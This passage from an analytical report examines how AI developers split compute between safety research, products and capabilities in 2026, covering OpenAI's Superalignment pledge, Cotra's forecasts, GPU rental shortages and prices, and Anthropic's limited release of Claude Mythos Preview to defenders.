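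Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment. His claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products. It could still be true of compute if R&D's share was closer to two thirds and nearly all of that went to long-term research. The complaints came largely from teams working on images and video, so they are not direct evidence about safety research. But an alignment team that needs chips for work with no near-term use in ChatGPT has to get them from the same executives, who have the same incentives.

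Limiting capabilities research does not automatically free compute for defense either. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI reports that researchers found other uses for the compute. Some of these may have been safety projects, but the figures don't separate them. Cotra's plan to redirect AI labor during the critical period would therefore need someone to decide where the freed chips go. Otherwise, ordinary research would probably absorb most of them.

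Companies have a strong reason to pay for safety work that lets them train or release a model, as OpenAI's tests in July and August show. Research on the dangers of models two generations away has no such immediate benefit. A pledge such as OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment research can in principle protect longer-term research from later pressure.

The opportunity cost could also fall. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of future compute, according to Tom's Hardware, and some of the contracts charge a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the company has the revenue to support it. An hour of defensive work would then no longer cost $55 in lost sales, which favors waiting. But capabilities researchers would still want the spare chips, and OpenAI's researchers found new uses for theirs in about a week.

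### The rest of the world's compute

Epoch AI judged that the five frontier AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its later median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is between 38% and 51% of the 12 to 16 million then running, so "less than half" is likely but not certain. The figures for Google and Meta are especially rough because they rest on guesses about how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI lab.

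Much of the rest goes to recommending posts and advertisements, generating images or running models from smaller developers. A defender can rent some of it. A thousand H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $1.5 million a month, but the defender could not run Claude or GPT on them, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' parameters private. The defender could instead run an open-weight model or do alignment experiments on small models. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". That may well be good enough for finding known kinds of flaws in old code, but it is less reassuring if the attackers have a frontier model and the defenders don't.

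Building a frontier model with rented chips would cost far more than the final training run. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. Companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, and MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D compute in a year. But that approach produces a model behind the frontier, and a defender can get such a model more cheaply by downloading it.

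Developers can increase the supply of frontier AI labor by renting chips from other companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But Anthropic's managers decide how much of the rented compute goes to defense, as they do with the rest of its compute.

The share of the world's compute outside the leading developers may also shrink. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Long-term contracts already cover much of the rest, so defenders who plan to use rented chips and open-weight models may find it easier to secure them now than in the critical period.

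## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment research

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it, and they hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. They planned to use AI labor, first building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scaling up the work with "vast amounts of compute".

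In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that work on aligning superintelligent AI would get 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Its main bet in basic research was a new team, but it expected many teams to contribute.

### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned. The company then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. The more specific claims come from anonymous sources.

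*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI sets compute budgets quarterly, and researchers can request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said senior executives routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total compute was far below the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

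Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources agreed that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its allocation. The team apparently had no way to make the company's managers honor the public pledge.

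The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their OpenAI shares, so outsiders can't check how much of the budget each of them saw. Leike's public complaint supports their claim that there was a shortage, but not their account of its size. OpenAI's managers may also have doubted that 25 people could make good use of a fifth of the company's chips. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

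In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

The original announcement supports part of this reply, since it said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and said this work would add to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The later description, "AI safety", covers both, so OpenAI could count toward the 20% compute that it would have needed anyway to make ChatGPT safer.

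In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker investigation of Altman that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. OpenAI's accounts have not confirmed this finding either. If it is right, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of a 20% share, and even less in useful computation, because older chips do less work per hour. Even if OpenAI's total compute had doubled since the pledge, 1% to 2% of the new total would be only 2% to 4% of the old one.

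OpenAI could still keep the promise as literally worded, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work may count. The claim that Superalignment itself got far less than a fifth is much better supported.

### What the wording left open

OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date", which excluded anything it bought later. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include capacity under contract. The limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post reported in its headline that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and its article described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read as including future purchases.

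How the compute would be spread over time was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

For example, a company might have 100 chips when it makes the promise and grow steadily to 1,000 chips over the next four years. One chip running for a year is one chip-year.

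| Reading of the promise | Chip-years for alignment | Share of all compute over four years | Share at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of whatever the company has at the time | 313 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 of the original chips for four years | 80 | 5.1% | 2% |
| 5 of the original chips for four years | 20 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 chip for three years, then 17 for one year | 20 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Under the reading in the headlines, alignment research would get nearly 16 times as much compute as under either of the last two. Tenfold growth is probably too low an estimate for OpenAI, because the pledge covers four years and, by Epoch AI's figures, the company's planned compute spending for 2026 is already about seven times what it spent in 2024.

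Saving most of the compute for the last year could have been sensible, because the automated researcher might be ready by then and better software would get more work out of each old chip. But 17 chips would have to support research on aligning models that the company was building with most of the other 983. If the work is deferred, the amount of compute promised needs to grow with the company, but OpenAI based its promise on its stock of compute in July 2023.

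### Cotra's forecast for AI workers

Ajeya Cotra expects something similar to happen to AI labor once the critical period begins. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined a developer with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people and guessed that "maybe only 100 of them" would work on AI safety. She thinks this is the most likely way for the companies' alignment plans to fail, more likely than the models being too misaligned to help.

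Her guess is 0.1% of the workforce. The table compares it with the share Superalignment reportedly received and the share OpenAI promised. The last column assumes that making the next generation of models safe takes 5,000 years of expert work, divided perfectly among the workers.

| Share of 100,000 AI workers | Working on safety | Other workers for each safety worker | Time to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
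| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 50 years |
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 to 2,000 | 99 to 49 | 5 to 2.5 years |
| 20% | 20,000 | 4 | 3 months |

If the developer had twelve months, it would need to assign at least 5% of its AI workers to the job. Real research is harder to divide than this estimate assumes, and a safety team also needs chips for experiments, so a share of compute is only roughly comparable to a share of workers.

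Cotra notes that 100 AI workers may still outnumber the people who worked on safety before. A company could then truthfully say that AI had more than doubled its safety workforce, even as that workforce fell further behind the other 99,900 AI workers.

She is pessimistic for several reasons. Competitors will put the company under enormous pressure to stay ahead. In its safety plans, the company says that AI will help with safety, but when she spoke it had not specified there what fractions of its AI and human labor would do so. Large organizations also find it hard to change course abruptly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that managers who had not planned the change might still be debating it when the time ran out.

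The Superalignment case supports Cotra on the first two points. OpenAI published a number, but it was vague enough to mean very different amounts of compute, and the team still had to compete for chips every quarter. But her guess that 0.1% of AI labor would go to safety is a round number from an illustration, and it is far below the roughly 3% of staff that Glass.ai found working on safety at four leading developers. For her guess to come true, safety's share of these companies' AI labor would have to be about 30 times smaller than its share of their human staff.

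### What alignment research receives now

Developers rarely publish how they split their research compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), however, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026.

Six percent of 100,000 AI workers would be 6,000, or 60 times Cotra's figure, and they would finish the 5,000 years of work in ten months. At the rate Anthropic spent on research and internal use in the first half of 2026, 6% comes to about $14 million a week. Research and internal use took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, so safety's 6% was roughly 4% of the total, still well short of the 20% OpenAI seemed to promise.

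The estimate covers only one week at one company, which used its own definition of safety. It is also weak evidence about AI labor in particular. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute that week. If safety's share of that work was also 6%, AI labor on safety used only about 0.7% of the research compute. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how much the safety teams rely on agents. Cotra's forecast is about a period of fiercer competition, so a 6% share in July 2026 weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it.

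Some useful alignment research is already cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic had nine AI agents work in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

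At that price, Anthropic could run about 750 such projects a week with the compute it already uses for safety. Finding 750 suitable problems would be much harder. The agents could tell when an idea had worked because they had a score to improve, but many of the hardest questions in alignment have no such score.

### Raising the share gradually

Cotra hopes that companies will steadily increase the share of their internal AI labor that goes to safety as their models improve, preferably on a schedule. That way, they wouldn't need a huge jump at the start of the critical period.

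Growth in a company's compute makes it much easier to raise safety's share gradually. Suppose compute triples each year, which is about 32% growth a quarter, and safety starts with 6%. If the company raises safety's share to 8% over one quarter, safety gets 75% more compute and the rest of the company still gets 29% more. If it raises the share to 50% over the same quarter, the rest of the company loses 30% of its compute. Managers could make the smaller change without taking chips from existing projects, but the larger one would require them to stop projects while competing with other companies.

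The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit to giving safety 25% of their compute by the time a model reaches 205 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The ECI combines benchmark results into one score. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169 points and cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top experts.

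Ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The threshold of 205 comes from comparing the costliest AI attack so far, which ptd puts at $3 billion to $6 billion, with the $700 billion of damage from Chernobyl. Chernobyl's damage is about seven doublings of the attack's, and ptd assumes that danger doubles every five points. Ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and the post gives no evidence that the damage a model can do tracks its benchmark scores so closely. Still, the proposal corrects a fault in OpenAI's pledge, because the required share rises as models become more capable.

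EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed how a company that tracked where its compute goes could, for example, reserve resources for safety work or limit the share that AI research agents may use. Wiblin suggested that rivals could agree to spend half their compute on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra thought such a contract would raise serious antitrust problems, but that governments might make an exception or coordinate the companies themselves.

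### What counts as safety, and who checks

A law could require the same thing of every developer, but Cotra doubts it would be easy to write. If half of all compute has to go to safety, someone must decide which projects qualify. She imagines auditors asking each team leader what they are working on. That would take regulators with deep technical knowledge, and she said there were few of them.

Much of the work is hard to classify. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, among its techniques for aligning AI. The same technique helped make ChatGPT a successful product. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism in 2024, they wrote of "harmony of safety and capabilities" and emphasized testing models under development. A company that takes this view could sincerely count much of its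 ordinary work as safety.

Monitoring alone could use up much of a quota. Constantin reported a 20% overhead for OpenAI's monitoring, which is about 17% of the combined compute for the monitoring and the work being monitored. If the same overhead applied to everything OpenAI runs, and monitoring counted as safety, the company would be most of the way to 20% without running any alignment experiments.

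A promise that outsiders could check would therefore have to be much more specific than OpenAI's. It could cover all the compute a company uses each quarter, counted in H100 equivalents so that the company couldn't meet the target with its oldest chips. It would also need to list the research that qualifies and give a separate figure for monitoring. An auditor could then compare records of chip use with the target, and would also need to know which compute requests managers had refused. Deciding what a project is really for would still take judgment, but the auditor could at least confirm how many chips it had used.

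Companies could start reporting before anyone agrees on a target. Cotra would like them to disclose how they split staff, internal AI labor and fine-tuning effort between safety and capabilities. She adds that the reports must not create perverse incentives. A company can improve its numbers by relabeling projects, which is much easier than reallocating chips.

For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would help show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. One measure, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor, would show how far compute is replacing researchers,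 but a regulator would still need separate figures for safety.

### Where the extra compute would come from

A company can take compute for safety from its customers or from capabilities research. The economist Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

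Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer exposed to the risks of each capability level, and customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better depends on how much customers will gain after the period of rapid progress. If they will gain a great deal, delay would lose them a lot and the compute should come from customers, but if they will gain less, some should come from capabilities research too.

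In Gan's baseline case, shifting compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers these probabilities by at most one more percentage point. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so these percentages depend on Gan's assumptions.

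Gan's model also supports making the promise in advance. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is another reason to define the promise narrowly, since a company that can count work on its products as safety has a strong incentive to choose projects that also make its models more powerful.

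But Gan measures the services that customers would lose, while a company also has to consider its revenue. Anthropic earns nearly seven times what it spends on serving paying customers, so taking the compute from them would lose it a lot of money. It might prefer to take the compute from capabilities research, or not to provide it at all.

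## The compute shortage of 2026 and the price of AI labor

Defenders who don't work for an AI developer have to compete with everyone else for chips and models, which were in short supply in early 2026. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The short-term rent for Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in April in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

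H100 rents did not fall as Blackwell chips arrived, although most observers had expected them to. Demand grew because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots do. Traffic from software that calls OpenAI's models directly grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March. Supply also tightened. Memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers.

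Even buyers with money often couldn't find AI chips to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. CoreWeave, a large chip rental company, had raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and now required smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one.

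AI developers ran short of compute too. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that work at peak hours would use up their limits faster, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Its service for software developers was down for about 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8, an uptime of 98.95%. Established cloud companies usually manage 99.99%, which would allow 13 minutes of outages over the same period. OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was giving up other projects for the same reason.

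### From shortage to fears of a glut

GPU rents were still climbing in the autumn. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that they had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The level of rents is less certain than the direction. In mid-October one index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

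The chip rental market began to loosen in November. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and smaller customers, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). It also began offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. Anthropic leases those chips now and will reportedly not renew, though neither company has confirmed this. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". New American rules may account for part of it, because they stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers and so leave more for other customers.

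Rents were still high at the end of November. In the week to November 28, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the H200 rose 14.7% to $6.88, while the B300, another Blackwell chip, fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 price is more than twice the $4.08 that alarmed buyers in April, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

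SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says rents are rising for large training clusters and falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. SpaceX rents out chips, so his claim about large clusters needs independent confirmation. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, think SpaceX merely lowered its price for small customers to near what Anthropic and Google already paid. If so, small customers had been paying roughly 25% to 55% more for the same kind of chip.

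Anthropic responded to its own shortage by buying much more compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. From December it is due to pay SpaceX alone $3.1 billion a month.

### Rationing by price, quota and contract

When demand exceeds supply, a seller can raise the price until enough buyers give up. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that he expects AI companies to do this eventually, but that for now they would rather limit usage so that everyone can still use the product. They are also competing for users, which makes raising prices risky.

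Flat-rate subscriptions make usage limits almost unavoidable. A subscriber who uses a model ten times as heavily as another uses about ten times as much compute, but still pays $20 a month. Developers can also save compute by sending easy questions to a smaller model or by making a model think for less time. Anthropic had lowered the default thinking setting of its coding tool a few weeks before it tightened the limits. For customers with hard problems, a weaker default at the same subscription price is effectively a price rise.

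Companies that rent out chips also ration them. They seldom change their list prices for short-term rentals, so prices can stay the same for months while the chips run out. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of chips in use as a better sign of demand than the price. A defender who planned from price lists in March could have concluded that compute was affordable when none was available.

Most of the compute goes to customers with long contracts. AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. The companies that rent out the chips like these deals because they can borrow against them. Developers also renew their leases on older H100s, so those chips don't become available for shorter contracts.

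A nonprofit might need 64 H100s for a three-month research project. At $2.35 per chip-hour, they would cost about $330,000. If the only provider with available chips requires a three-year contract, the total at the same rate is nearly $4 million, and a 20% prepayment is about $790,000, more than twice the rent for the three months the nonprofit needs. It could sublet the chips afterwards, as SemiAnalysis has heard of some renters doing, but it would lose money if rents fell. Few organizations funded by annual grants could take that risk.

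Price rises hurt nonprofits and other small buyers because their budgets are fixed. Quotas are better for those who need little. A volunteer who checks a few files a day may never reach the limit, but might be priced out of an open auction. Quotas hurt heavy users most, however much they are willing to pay. Under a quota, a security group that wants to audit a large body of code in a week may need a month. It can recover some of that time by working at night if off-peak limits are higher, as they were in March, when Anthropic temporarily doubled its off-peak allowance. A team responding to an attack in progress can't wait for off-peak hours, and an outage hurts it more than either a quota or a high price.

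Buyers without ties to a provider are at a further disadvantage. The investor Tunguz predicted in the spring that developers would reserve their best models for their most profitable or strategic customers, and that those models might become too expensive for anyone else. He noted that Anthropic had limited its newest model to about forty organizations, though Anthropic also had security reasons for doing so.

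### Three prices for AI labor

Between late August and late November 2026, the rent for a B200 chip rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. A buyer of AI labor has to distinguish the prices of an hour on a chip, a fixed level of performance, and a task done by the newest model. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily chip prices per hour and per million output tokens, but neither unit measures how much useful work a customer gets.

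The steepest estimated price declines are for tokens at a fixed level of performance. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of the cheapest model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score (cited in Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). But newer models often use more tokens for the same question because they reason at length before answering. If a token costs a tenth as much and the model needs five times as many, the answer still costs half as much.

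*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its token price by the number of tokens it needed. The researchers work at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, and their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold a year on competition mathematics.

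The estimated price fall for programming, the work closest to software security, is also about 5-fold. But that estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a price rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall. Anyone planning to audit software cheaply next year therefore has much weaker evidence than they might assume from the headline figure of "5 to 10 times".

Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model through the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Record scores come from larger models that reason for longer, and the extra computation has outweighed the falling price per token. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the benchmark constant, performance on the science questions improved only about half as fast. They warn that if frontier models keep getting more expensive to run, access may concentrate among a smaller group of users with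 large budgets.

Zhu estimates a much slower fall in the price of a fixed level of capability. He matched 21,024 advertised prices with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Once a model is on sale, its price falls only about 7% a year. After adjusting for the better models that came onto the market, he estimates that prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. In his central estimate, all of that fall came in 2025, much of it in the months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale, and none came between January and July 2026.

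A 5-fold fall in a year is a drop of 80%, twice Zhu's figure. The gap is partly because Gundlach and colleagues followed the best-value models, while Zhu's index covers both good and bad deals. A defender can choose the best deal, so following the best-value models seems closer to what a careful buyer would pay. Yet when Zhu looked only at the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, prices fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The two studies also cover different periods and measure capability differently.

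Leaked test questions may explain some of the rest. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could check showed a pattern consistent with the questions having been in the models' training data. Without those six, his estimate of the annual fall drops to about 29%, and its confidence interval includes zero. Leaks could have inflated the MIT estimates too, because a cheap model trained on the answers can match an older model's score without matching its ability.

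Zhu's data do not show whether the price of a completed *task* fell, after adjusting for quality. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. That is too little data to test the estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. He also used list prices, which omit any discounts, and most of his indexes give unused models as much weight as popular ones.

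### When a 40% rise in chip rent matters

The table shows what a job that costs $1,000 today would cost a year later. The last column adds a 40% rise in chip rent, assuming sellers pass the full increase on to buyers.

| What the defender buys a year later | Cost on trend | Cost with chip rent 40% higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same number of chip-hours | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Today's performance, if its price falls 10-fold a year | $100 | $140 |
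| Today's performance, if its price falls 5-fold a year | $200 | $280 |
| Today's performance, if its price falls 40% a year | $600 | $840 |
| The newest model, if its cost rises 3-fold a year | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| The newest model, if its cost rises 18-fold a year | $18,000 | $25,200 |

If the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5-fold a year, the rent rise matters little, because the falling price offsets it in about two and a half months. If the price falls by only 40% a year, the rent rise cancels most of the saving.

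The third row is somewhat too favorable, because part of the past fall came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a given amount of computing performance became 30% cheaper each year. If it becomes 40% more expensive instead, the 5-fold fall shrinks to

5 × 0.7 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5-fold,

and the job costs $400. With a rise of 160%, like the H200's, it would cost about $740. The one-year H100 contracts of early 2026 were therefore a small problem for anyone who could use a cheaper model each year, but the rents of that autumn were a serious one.

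Frontier developers may not pass on the whole rise in chip rents. Anthropic earns nearly seven times what it spends on serving paying customers, so it could absorb a 40% rise in that cost by giving up only about 6% of its revenue. This helps explain how its token prices could fall while B200 rents rose. Companies that sell access to open-weight models are less able to absorb higher costs, because anyone with chips can offer the same model and competition keeps prices near cost. Higher rents may therefore make open-weight models, the fallback option, more expensive without changing the price of frontier models.

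Slower price declines also weaken the case for waiting. By the astronomers' formula, the shortest job worth delaying is about five months if prices fall 10-fold a year, seven and a half months if they fall 5-fold, and 13 months if they fall 2.5-fold. With Zhu's 40% yearly fall, it is nearly two years, almost as long as it was for ordinary computers in 1999. A defender who needs the newest model saves nothing by waiting, because that model's cost per task has been rising.

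The price that matters to defenders depends on the threat they face. For known kinds of flaws in old code, it is the price of a fixed level of performance, which is falling by nearly every estimate. Defenders whose attackers have the newest model may have to pay the frontier price. Alignment researchers who study the newest models have no cheaper substitute.

### An ordinary investment cycle or a preview of the critical period

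Much of what happened in 2026 looks like an ordinary investment cycle. Heim points out that chip factories are extremely expensive to leave idle, so manufacturers hesitate to build before they have customers. When demand surges, prices rise, everyone orders at once, and much of the new supply later arrives together. JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same few customers for the same orders.

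In a surplus, companies with heavy debt could cut prices steeply to keep their chips in use. CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, and a company with payments that large can't leave chips idle for long. In April, Bank of America analysts expected demand to exceed supply through at least 2029, but by late November investors were worried about a glut. Neither view is a reliable guide to what a chip will cost in the critical period, which could begin in a shortage or a surplus.

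The shortage is better evidence about how quickly supply can respond. If ten times as many people use AI and each uses it ten times as heavily, the world needs about 100 times the compute, and nobody can build that many data centers in a few months. In spring 2026, buyers of new capacity had to wait about six months. If the critical period lasts about twelve months, as Cotra suggests, a defender who orders chips at the start could lose half of it waiting.

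During the shortage, developers with long contracts kept their chips and added more, while small customers paid extra or went without. There is no obvious reason for who gets chips first to change in the critical period, when developers would want them even more. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools already return five to ten times what they cost, so chip rents could rise a long way before users cut back. If AI could do most AI research, each chip might be worth even more to a developer trying to stay ahead.

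The cause of the shortage matters more than the level of rents. A shortage caused by expensive memory or a fashion for AI video should ease as factories catch up. One caused by developers' own research agents could last, because better agents would make every additional chip more useful to the developer. An early sign of demand from research agents would be rents rising for large training clusters while falling for small ones. Musk claims to see this split, but SpaceX's price cut supports only his claim that rents for small clusters are falling.

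If he is right, small defenders may find it easier to rent chips even as developers compete harder for the chips they need. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open-weight models. Defenders who already have money could use a glut of chips to get shorter rental contracts and run open-weight models.

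## Claude Mythos Preview and the contest over who could use it

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, most defenders could not buy it. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations it had chosen. It widened access in stages over the next six months, and the White House became more involved in the decisions.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers crash, spy on or take over a computer. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program,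 in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Criminals and hostile states could use the same ability, and Anthropic had no safeguards that would reliably block attacks while allowing defensive work. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft, leaked before the launch, that warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore wanted to give the defenders of widely used systems "a head start".

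It did this through a program called Project Glasswing. Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It chose members whose systems make up a large part of what attackers around the world could target.

Members received up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if shared equally. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a day of software work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so this would equal 100,000 to 1 million working days of AI labor. The real amount was probably smaller, because a model auditing a large program also uses input tokens to read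 it, and because Epoch AI based its estimate on GPT-5.

Most other defenders had to wait. Anthropic later acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications companies were not well represented among the first members. Smaller firms had little chance under a rule that favored systems used by millions of people. Anthropic named no foreign government among the launch partners, although Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate program, but Anthropic did not say how many it would accept.

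### Thousands of flaws found, hundreds repaired

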